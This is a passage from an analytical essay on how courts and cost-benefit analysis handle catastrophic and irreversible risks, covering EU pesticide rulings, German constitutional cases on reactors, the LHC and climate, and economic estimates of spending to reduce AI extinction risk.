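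Because the three substances were already approved, the Commission had to show that they no longer met the approval criteria, but it needed only solid and convincing evidence that could reasonably raise doubts about whether they did. The companies wanted time to fill the gaps in the data, and the Commission and Bayer agreed that this would take at least a year or two. The court held that the Commission could put immediate protection first.

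The companies also complained that the Commission had not done an impact assessment, which they said its own communication required. The court replied that the communication does not require a formal written report or a precise calculation. If officials knew all the consequences of acting and of not acting, they would not need the precautionary principle. It was enough that the Commission had learned about the good and bad effects, economic and otherwise, and taken them into account.

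The proof that it had done so was modest. A background annex to an internal note for the responsible commissioner gave the main results of a study the companies had commissioned on the economic and environmental effects of a ban. The annex also mentioned that environmental groups, and a study for the European Parliament, favoured a total ban.

The Commission also relied on the experience of Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia, which had suspended some uses for several years without reporting any damage to farming or the environment. Syngenta objected that the Commission had never investigated, and that "if one does not look one will not find". The court held that the Commission could rely on the absence of such reports from the member states.

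The judges did look at the substance to some extent. They thought the restrictions would hurt farmers less than Syngenta claimed, partly because member states could grant exemptions of up to 120 days when no alternative was available. But they rejected the complaint without asking whether the benefit to bees was worth the remaining harm.

The other case concerned fipronil, an insecticide that BASF sold. The General Court annulled the rule limiting fipronil to greenhouse crops and a few vegetables such as leeks and onions (General Court press release, 2018). It did so because the Commission had not first assessed how acting, compared with not acting, would affect the various interests at stake. BASF could not challenge a related ban on treated seeds, because it did not sell such seeds.

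The court treated the missing assessment as a breach of the precautionary principle. A regulator must therefore consider the costs of a precaution for it to be lawful, however grave the danger. The court annulled the limits because the Commission had not made this assessment. It did not find that fipronil was safe or that protecting bees was too expensive, so the Commission could have made the assessment and proposed the same limits again. The judgment came nearly five years after the Commission adopted the limits.

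Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, point out that the Commission has since set itself a stricter standard than the court applied in *Bayer*. Its 2017 handbook for officials calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle. If the courts enforce this, an annex of background information may no longer be enough. But a stricter documentation requirement would not catch a thorough assessment that strikes a poor balance.

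Bozzini and Stokes also doubt that scientific assessment and political choice are as separate as the court assumes. The Commission gave the food-safety agency a short deadline, so the agency finished before guidance on testing for risks to bees was ready. The companies said this was why the agency could not rule out some of the risks. The political decision about how quickly to act affected what the scientists could conclude.

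### Deference when the harm is permanent

Under the judgments, a regulator may consider a harm's reversibility, along with its severity and delayed effects, when deciding which risks are unacceptable. The court does not apply a different test to irreversible harm or say how much heavier a burden such harm can justify.

The licensing rule would very probably survive this kind of review if the legislature had commissioned a serious scientific assessment and considered the $100 billion cost. It might well survive at ten times the cost, too, since the case law gives no figure at which a burden becomes manifestly excessive. A deferential court can take account of such differences in cost, which Alexy's scale cannot, but it has no reason to act on them until the legislature's judgement becomes plainly wrong.

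There is a good argument for this restraint when the harm is permanent. A regulator can later lift a ban that judges wrongly upheld, but if they wrongly strike one down and resistance spreads, no later judgment can make the medicine effective again. However, the argument holds only if the ban reduces the danger, which the industry federations in *Pfizer* disputed, and if somebody eventually lifts a mistaken ban. The European Commission said in 2000 that precautionary measures should remain while the data are incomplete and the risk is too high to impose on society. Further studies can settle the matter for antibiotics, but ten safe years would tell us little about whether the chance of extinction had been 10 in 10,000 or zero. A mistaken rule meant to prevent extinction could therefore last a long time.

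Deference also protects regulators who decide to wait. In both antibiotic cases, the court said that the authority must choose between waiting for more research and acting on what it knows. If the Council had followed its scientific committee and left virginiamycin on the market, it could have defended that decision by citing the same discretion. The court's reasoning gives regulators similar discretion to wait or to act, even though wrongly waiting is usually worse when the harm is irreversible.

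That room has limits, as the General Court's *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) shows. An environmental association sued the Commission over the extension of a pesticide's approval and won. The Court of Justice was more restrained when a French criminal court asked it whether the Union's pesticide regulation was compatible with the precautionary principle. It found nothing to cast doubt on the regulation's validity. The commentary *Fact or Fiction* objects that the judges said what the principle requires of the legislature but then tested only whether the regulation was adequate in general.

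## What courts do when the state is accused of doing too little

Pfizer, Bayer and BASF all complained that regulators had gone too far, which is the complaint proportionality was designed to address. If the legislature in the licensing example looked at the figures and decided to do nothing, it would not restrict anyone's freedom, so a citizen who fears extinction would have no interference to challenge. The citizen would have to argue instead that the state breaches a duty to protect people by tolerating a danger that others create.

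### The duty to protect

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees everyone's life and physical integrity. Its constitutional judges read this to mean that the state must not injure people and must also protect them from injury by others, including through pollution.

Courts enforce a state's duty to protect people much less strictly than its duty not to interfere with their rights. The German Federal Constitutional Court explained why in *Climate Change* (2021), usually called *Neubauer*. A court that finds unlawful interference can order the state to stop a particular act, but a duty to protect can be met in many ways. A state could protect people from a dangerous machine by banning it, licensing it, inspecting it or moving everyone who lives nearby, and the right to life does not determine which. The court therefore leaves the choice to the legislature. It finds a breach only if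 the state has taken no precautions at all, if its precautions are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal of protection.

Under this standard, deference favours inaction. A court that defers to the legislature when a firm challenges a ban will also defer when a citizen challenges the lack of one, so the danger will remain. In the licensing example, the legislature could probably defeat the citizen's lawsuit by passing a much weaker rule.

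The citizen also has more to prove. A firm that can't sell its insecticide has obviously lost something, but the citizen's injury hasn't happened and may never happen. The citizen must therefore first show that there is a danger.

### Kalkar and the risk that everyone must bear

In December 1972, German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Fast breeders make plutonium as they run and can produce more fuel than they use. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. The appeal court was alarmed by the plutonium and thought parliament should have written more specific rules for this type of reactor, so it referred the question to the German Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the existing law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

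The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The appeal court considered this too vague, but the constitutional judges thought the vagueness made people safer, because a standard tied to scientific knowledge becomes stricter as scientists learn more. If parliament had fixed a detailed standard in 1972, operators could have gone on meeting it long after scientists had discovered new dangers.

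The judges then had to decide how much danger the Act let officials accept. They held that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the harm would be. But officials could license a reactor without absolute certainty that it would cause no future damage. The court drew the line at what it called practical reason. The uncertainty beyond that line is the residual risk. It is unavoidable because human knowledge is limited, and all citizens have to bear it as part of living in a technological society.

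The court gave no figure for this boundary, and a figure might not have captured what it meant. Engineers could calculate that a known type of accident has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year. They could also guard against every accident they can think of and still worry about one that nobody has thought of. The court's definition fits the second case better, because it attributes residual risk to the limits of human knowledge.

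On that reading, the danger in the licensing example isn't residual, because everyone knows about it and agrees that its probability is 10 in 10,000. The government would find it easier to argue that citizens have to live with the danger if its probability were unknown, which is an uncomfortable result. The court reduced this problem by requiring the state to make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and by holding that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if new developments call it into question.

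A duty to reconsider suits a technology that people can try out on a small scale. The judges stressed that the Kalkar reactor was only a prototype and that parliament would not decide on industrial use until the 1990s at the earliest. They said only the future would show whether the decision to allow the reactor was useful or harmful. (The reactor was finished but never switched on.) A reactor accident could have been disastrous for the farmer, but parliament could still have tightened the law afterwards, which would be impossible after human extinction.

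### The complaint about black holes

In 2010 the court considered a claim that a physics experiment could destroy the Earth. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had built the Large Hadron Collider, which makes protons collide at almost the speed of light. According to one theory of gravity, the collisions might create microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of them would survive, draw in the matter around it and grow. She said that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left.

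CERN has legal immunity in its member states, so the claimant sued one of them, Germany. She wanted the government to use its influence to keep the collider's collision energy down to a level that older machines had reached, at least until someone had disproved the warning by experiment or observation.

Most physicists thought the collider was safe, for several reasons. They were not sure that it could make black holes. If it did, Stephen Hawking's theory predicted that these would evaporate immediately. If Hawking was wrong and they were stable, cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history without doing any harm. Astronomers can also observe white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

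The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear the complaint but set out a standard that sounds very favourable to people worried about extinction. The greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. Harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded, judged by the current state of science and technology. If there is an intelligible way for such harm to occur, and scientists are discussing it or at least cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is itself taking part in the activity, it must stop.

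The complaint failed at an earlier point, because the complainant first had to give a coherent account of how the danger could arise. The court's demands were fairly specific:

- She could not rely on a general distrust of the laws of physics.
- She had to deal with the counterexamples and attempted refutations that other scientists had put forward, at an adequate technical level.
- Her supporting assumptions could not contradict the established knowledge of the field. Some of hers, involving an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", had not been published or even worked out in outline.
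- Other people had to be able to check the proposed chain of causes independently.
- She could not meet any of these demands by challenging the state to prove her wrong.

The judges said that even a complainant who alleges the destruction of the Earth must still show some conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster. The court therefore accepts a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but it always requires a minimum explanation of how that harm could occur. It distinguished *Kalkar* because nobody in that case disputed that a reactor contains deadly radioactive material, and the only question was whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the government denied that the danger existed.

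The fixed minimum makes sense because, if a bigger catastrophe needed less explanation, anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a big enough one, and officials could not tell a serious warning from an unfounded one. The court was also protecting the freedom of research, which the Basic Law guarantees. Experiments at the edge of knowledge can always produce surprises, so requiring certainty would end most of them.

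The permanence of the harm did help the complainant on one procedural point. She had lost only her requests for an emergency order, and the main lawsuit was unfinished, so the government could have argued that she should complete it first. The judges accepted that the collider would probably reach the disputed energy before the lawsuit ended, and that if she was right, her loss would be final.

The court's decision to check so little once it had set its standard is more doubtful. The complainant objected that the government had adopted the majority view among physicists without examining it. The judges held that weighing scientific opinions is the executive's job and that a court cannot settle a scientific controversy. The outcome was easy to defend here because even the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted its models, and the majority thought they had been refuted. But the same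 approach would give much less protection if the majority had been careless.

A citizen suing over the licensing example would be in a far stronger position. Nobody disputes the danger in that example, and a 10 in 10,000 chance of extinction is not "practically excluded" on any natural reading. If the legislature did nothing, a court that took this standard seriously would have to find a breach. It might even have to find one if the legislature passed the rule, because the remaining 9 in 10,000 is not practically excluded either. That would be surprising, and the court could avoid it by holding that a rule which removes a tenth of the danger is not completely inadequate. In a real case, though, the state would deny that anyone knew the probability, and the dispute would return to whether the danger exists, which is the question on which the court helps complainants least.

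### Judging the reassurance instead of the physics

The American law professor Eric Johnson thinks judges can do more. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he finds that none of the lawsuits against CERN's collider had led to a ruling on whether it was safe. Physics World reported that a Swiss suit failed because of CERN's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, two plaintiffs sued to make the US government prepare an environmental impact statement, since it had helped pay for the machine. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American involvement was too slight, although she remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

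A court with jurisdiction would still have to decide whether it can forbid something merely because it is risky. American judges rarely forbid things on that ground. They usually deal with carelessness after someone has been hurt, and leave prevention to regulators and the police. Johnson's best counterexample is the 1946 case *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* A mining company in Kentucky was removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop it, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. The appeal court accepted that such a disaster was unlikely but reversed the decision, because "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

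Taken literally, that sentence would also require stopping the trains, because they sometimes kill people. The case is also easier than the collider case because everyone understands how a landslide kills, and the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable. The coal company's opponents would easily have met the German court's demand for a coherent explanation. The case does show that a court may act on a small probability of death when the mechanism is clear.

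For cases where it isn't clear, Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their reassuring conclusion. There are four things to look for:

| Possible flaw | What a judge could ask about the collider |
|---|---|
| Defective theory | Does the safety case collapse if one theory, such as Hawking's, turns out to be wrong? |
| Faulty scientific work | Could the calculations contain mistakes, and has anyone independent checked them? |
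| Credulity and neglect | Did the people in charge accept good news too readily or stop looking for problems? |
| Bias and influence | Do the authors of the safety case have something to gain from its conclusion? |

A judge can investigate all of these without solving an equation. The collider's safety case does well on theory, because the argument from cosmic rays is meant to hold even if Hawking was wrong. It does worse on bias, because nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and the laboratory boasted that half of the world's particle physicists did research there. Johnson points out that every potential expert witness has a personal stake, either in their career or in avoiding a black hole catastrophe.

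These tests measure how far to trust a reassurance, but they don't measure the danger itself. If a judge concludes that a safety report has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious mistake, that doesn't make the chance of disaster 1 in 100, because the machine could be safe even if the report is wrong. To estimate the danger, the judge also needs some idea of how likely a disaster would be if the report is wrong, which means considering the physics again. The tests are more useful for catching overconfidence, because a report with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong can't on its own establish that the danger is one in a billion.

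Johnson names artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that could produce the next such case. In a dispute over the licensing example, the question about bias would be hard to avoid if the developers employed most of the people able to assess their models. The German judges would probably leave that question to the government, while Johnson would have the court ask it.

### Neubauer and the carbon budget

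The claimants in *Neubauer* avoided the weak review of protective duties, though not through their main argument. Germany's 2019 climate law required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly limits up to that date but included little about later years. Several groups, including children in Germany and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, complained that this was not enough.

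The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the part of the complaint that relied on the state's duty to protect. It said that a strategy which didn't aim at climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, and that relying only on adaptation, such as flood defences and cooler cities, would be completely inadequate. Parliament had avoided both mistakes by adopting the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. The judges acknowledged that people might find this goal unambitious, but the science left room for judgement and adaptation could reduce some of the harm to health. The duty to protect extends to future generations, especially where processes are irreversible, but people not yet born have no rights that they could enforce today.

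The court then looked at the same law as a threat to *freedom*. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. The Basic Law obliges the state to limit climate change, and parliament had defined the limit by adopting the Paris goal.
2. A limit on warming implies a limit on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit, called the carbon budget.
3. Emissions are practically irreversible, so every tonne that the law allows now permanently reduces what is left.
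4. When the budget runs out, the constitution itself will require severe restrictions on anything that emits carbon dioxide, which at present includes much of private and working life.
5. By allowing generous emissions until 2030, the law was therefore already restricting people's freedom after 2030, and the state had to justify this restriction now.

If a hypothetical country may emit 100 more units in total and emits 9 a year for ten years, it has 10 left for all the years that follow. It must then stop almost at once or break its own limit. If it emits 6 a year instead, it has 40 left after ten years and much more time to develop alternatives.

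The court called the restriction an "advance interference-like effect". In *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets*, Minnerop considers that this revolutionised the traditional German concept of interference with rights. It allowed the court to treat a complaint that the state was doing too little as a complaint that it would later have to do too much. The judges could then apply the proportionality test, which is far stricter than asking whether precautions are completely inadequate. They held that one generation may not use up most of the budget while making little effort if this leaves the next with a drastic burden. That burden had to be proportionate when judged from today's standpoint, "while it is still possible to change course".

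This argument depended mostly on irreversibility. If people could cheaply remove carbon dioxide from the air, using much of the budget early would not limit anyone's later choices. The court also said that, because climate change is almost entirely irreversible, exceeding the temperature limit could be justified only under strict conditions, and that climate protection gains weight against other interests as warming gets worse. It still refused to give climate protection absolute priority.

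The practical result was modest. The yearly emissions limits up to 2030 stayed in force, and the judges gave parliament until the end of 2022 to decide for itself how emissions would fall after 2030.

The reasoning in *Neubauer* fits extinction poorly, because extinction risk does not build up over time as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. If humanity gets through ten years with a 10 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the next ten years are no more dangerous as a result. This weakens the complaint a citizen could bring if a legislature capped the total risk of extinction it would accept over a century and reckless policies today were using up the allowance. The court in *Neubauer* was also dividing the burden of restrictions between generations, and extinction would leave no later generation to bear its share. The reasoning fits better where a step taken now forces harsh controls later,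 for example if developers released a dangerous AI model that nobody could recall and the state then had to monitor everyone's computers.

### The climate rulings of 2024 and 2025

The European Court of Human Rights went further than the German judges in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, who are especially vulnerable to heat. It held that states must adopt and apply measures capable of mitigating the existing and potentially irreversible future effects of climate change. It gave states little discretion over whether to pursue that aim, but much more over how to pursue it. The court found that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its national emission limits through a carbon budget or in some other way. The court did find that a state had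 done too little, but the ruling concerned gaps in the legal framework, which a state can fill without anyone deciding how much protection is enough.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used the strongest language in its advisory opinion OC-32/25 (2025). It recognised a ban on human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends as a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty. Such a norm rules out weighing costs once conduct falls under it, so future disputes would probably be about what counts as irreversible damage and how likely it has to be.

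The International Court of Justice took a more graduated approach in its own advisory opinion on climate change (2025). It held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard is stringent because the threat is so serious. The risk of significant harm from an activity depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. This test resembles the German sliding scale, and neither is expressed in numbers.

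The European court applied its new approach in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), which concerned licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. It held that a state must assess the climate effects in good faith and on the best available science, including the emissions from burning the fuel, before allowing extraction. Norway had postponed part of that assessment when it granted the licences. The court found no breach, because the authorities could still complete the assessment before any extraction began. In the licensing example, this approach would require the legislature to have the danger properly assessed before developers trained the most powerful models, but it would not specify what the legislature should do if the risk were put at 10 in 10,000.

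## How cost-benefit analysis puts a price on extinction

The legislature could use cost-benefit analysis to reach an answer about a risk of 10 in 10,000, but someone would first have to put a price on people's lives. Regulators infer that price from how people value small risks, because most people would refuse any sum in return for certain death.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose two jobs differ only in danger and pay. The dangerous one kills 1 more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year extra. If 10,000 people take it, they earn an extra $10 million between them and, on average, one of them dies. The same price follows from each worker's own choice:

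**Value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ change in each person's risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million**

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance who will die. Each worker accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000, not certain death for $10 million. The price is reliable only for small risks, because the same person might well refuse a 1 in 10 chance of death for $1 million.

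Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people in surveys what they would pay for extra safety, or by observing what they buy and which jobs they take. As examples of the second method, Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite purchases of bike helmets and smoke alarms and the higher wages of people who service nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. Both methods are imperfect, because workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

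### The licensing rule at $10 million a life

The licensing rule lowers each person's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Among 400 million people, that means 40,000 fewer expected deaths. At $10 million per death avoided, the benefit is $400 billion, four times the $100 billion cost, so the rule passes. That works out to each person paying $250 over ten years for extra safety that they value at $1,000.

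This method captures differences that Alexy's scale could not. If the rule cost $10 trillion, its costs would exceed its benefits by 25 to 1. If it still cost $100 billion but lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, it would prevent 0.4 expected deaths, worth $4 million.

The benefit depends only on the change in risk. Reducing the risk from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 has the same $400 billion benefit as reducing it from 1 in 10,000 to zero, so the analyst never has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That question would matter a great deal to the German judges who wanted apocalyptic harm practically excluded.

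The calculation also leaves out everyone in other countries. Counting all eight billion people now alive at the same price per life raises the expected deaths prevented to 800,000 and the benefit to $8 trillion. The rule passes either way, but a $1 trillion version would pass only if the analysis included people in other countries.

### Break-even analysis

An analyst who doesn't know one of the numbers can work out how large it would have to be for costs and benefits to come out equal. Economists call this break-even analysis. Pricing all 400 million lives at $10 million each gives $4,000 trillion, and $100 billion is 1/40,000 of that. The rule is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 40,000. The analyst can do the same for any other number in the example while holding the rest fixed:

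| Number in question | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of extinction | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost of the rule | $100 billion | $400 billion |

The legislature should worry about the probability rather than the price of a life, since $2.5 million is far below the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can say that the rule cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, but legislators may still be able to judge whether the cut is bigger than 1 in 40,000. If the rule removes a tenth of the danger, they have to believe that the danger is at least 1 in 4,000 to justify the rule. Experts who put the danger at 1 in 100 and experts who put it at 1 in a million will still disagree about the rule, but they will know that their disagreement is about whether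 the danger reaches 1 in 4,000.

Break-even analysis also exposes verdicts that hang on very little. In the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to four dangers. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, lists them as asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. The accelerator was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared would produce a form of nuclear matter that could convert the whole Earth. Johnson sets out Posner's figures:

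| Item | Posner's figure |
|---|---|
| Research benefits over ten years | $2.1 billion |
| Construction and operation | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of extinction | 1 in 10 million a year for ten years |
| Price of extinction, after discounting | $500 trillion |

Posner valued a life at only $50,000, which put the cost of everyone's death at $300 trillion. He doubled this as a "crude adjustment" for future lives, then discounted the result to $500 trillion. A 1 in a million chance of that loss is an expected loss of $500 million. The collider's other benefits exceed its other costs by $400 million, so it fails the cost-benefit test by $100 million.

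The collider would have passed the cost-benefit test if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 13 million a year instead of 1 in 10 million, and nobody could justify choosing one figure over the other. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, physicists had concluded "beyond reasonable doubt" that the experiments were safe. Johnson shows that the result is just as sensitive to the price put on extinction. A different starting value for a life lowers that price to about $180 trillion, and the collider then passes by roughly $220 million. At $10 million a life, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the collider would fail by a wide margin. Posner also conceded that estimating the benefits of an accelerator is "difficult, maybe impossible".

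The licensing rule's fourfold margin is much larger than the collider's, but it is small compared with the disagreement among experts about how dangerous AI is.

### What American guidance requires

American agencies follow the September 2003 version of Circular A-4, a guide to cost-benefit analysis from the president's Office of Management and Budget. The office published a revision in November 2023, and agencies had to use it for proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order of 31 January 2025, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, which it did in February.

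The same order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new regulation's costs with the savings from those repeals. The requirement doesn't take benefits into account. Unless it could use an exemption, such as the one for national security, an agency issuing the licensing rule would have to find $100 billion of savings elsewhere, even though the rule's benefits are four times its costs.

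Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, quotes and criticises the 2003 circular's short passage on dangers without a usable probability. Under that passage, an agency may describe several plausible scenarios, add any information that helps show which is most likely, and consider more research before it makes a rule. Farber objects that the circular does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards. An agency that wants its analysis to look rigorous may then give catastrophes little attention. Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a danger without precedent. He proposes borrowing a framework from the guidelines for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know, and adding newer techniques from decision science.

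The circular says that more information is especially valuable before "irreversible or large upfront investments". Here "irreversible" describes the investment, so an agency could read the phrase as a reason to delay an expensive precaution. The circular also recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't express important benefits in money, which is probably its most useful advice for a rule meant to prevent extinction.

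The circular says that society must give some consideration to future generations, who cannot take part in today's choices. It suggests that agencies discount future effects as usual and discuss the consequences for those generations separately. This makes sense for people who will inherit a polluted river. But human extinction would leave no future people to affect, so an agency would have to decide for itself whether their absence is a loss.

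Even the practice of pricing lives has become less secure. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's reason was that the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency will still estimate how much each rule reduces emissions while it considers other techniques. W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt law professor who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

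The agency's argument would be stronger for extinction, since researchers can at least count the people air pollution kills. But it does not justify reporting a rule's costs in dollars and its benefits only in tonnes of emissions, because anyone who adds up the dollars will then treat the prevented deaths as worthless. A range of values or a break-even figure would show the uncertainty without leaving those deaths out of the total.

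### A $400 billion package against catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to actual proposals to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's distant future, often appeal to the vast number of people who might otherwise live. Shulman and Thornley think this argument demands too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those people never to exist, a government should impose extreme burdens on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out of office.

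Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. From these figures, Shulman and Thornley derive a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

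Their package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The benefit comes out as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
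3. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million a life, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

Most of the assumptions understate the package's net benefits. The calculation uses the Department of Transportation's lowest price for a life, and it puts all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. With the department's main price, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider the better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They also calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits, originally $646 billion, would still exceed the cost if only those people counted.

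The result depends mostly on step 1. The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if the true cut were half the assumed one. The paper defends its assumption by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but gives doubters no new reason to believe it.

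The argument is firmer for pandemics. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that, and the world has seen about one pandemic of that size per century, so the argument doesn't rely on guesses about an unprecedented event. AI research accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. Under the same cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction sounds modest, but there is no historical record to check it against.

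### Jones's model of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income should go to reducing the danger from AI. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. If the danger from AI is at least as large, spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable.

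Jones treats the comparison as only suggestive and grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues implied that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Another problem is that 0.3% is the death rate *with* the precautions. The lost output went toward lowering the death rate to that level from whatever it would have been without them.

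A more direct argument uses the price of a life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000). The $100,000 is 5–10% of income a year when spread over ten to twenty years. This is what people would pay to remove the whole danger, so Jones needs a model to account for spending that removes only part of it.

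In the model, one representative person divides their income between consumption and safety during a period of about ten years. At the end, humanity either dies out or survives, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. More spending on safety means less consumption now and a better chance of having a later life. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar does equally well in either use. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors:

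**Safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The full version assumes that money can remove only half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones finds that the best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result varies with the assumptions:

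| Change to the assumptions | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. A survey Jones cites gives some reason to consider that wider range, since the median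 AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. Someone who gives up 15.8% of $56,000 in consumption every year for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, their chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The model seems to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the loss of only one year's consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, the rough answer of 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, and the best share to spend under the main assumptions becomes zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages would fall too.

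The figures come from the March 2025 version. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

Spending on safety can still be justified after the correction, but the case depends more on how much the money reduces the risk. In a country of 400 million people that is as rich as the United States, $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's GDP. Under Jones's main assumptions, the first $100 billion would remove about 0.1% of the risk. The hypothetical licensing rule passes the cost-benefit test so easily because it removes 10% of the risk for the same money, which makes it about a hundred times as effective. Shulman and Thornley's package is about ten times as effective as Jones's first dollars. Evidence about what a real AI rule does would therefore help more in judging whether the rule is worth its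 cost than a better estimate of the value of a life.

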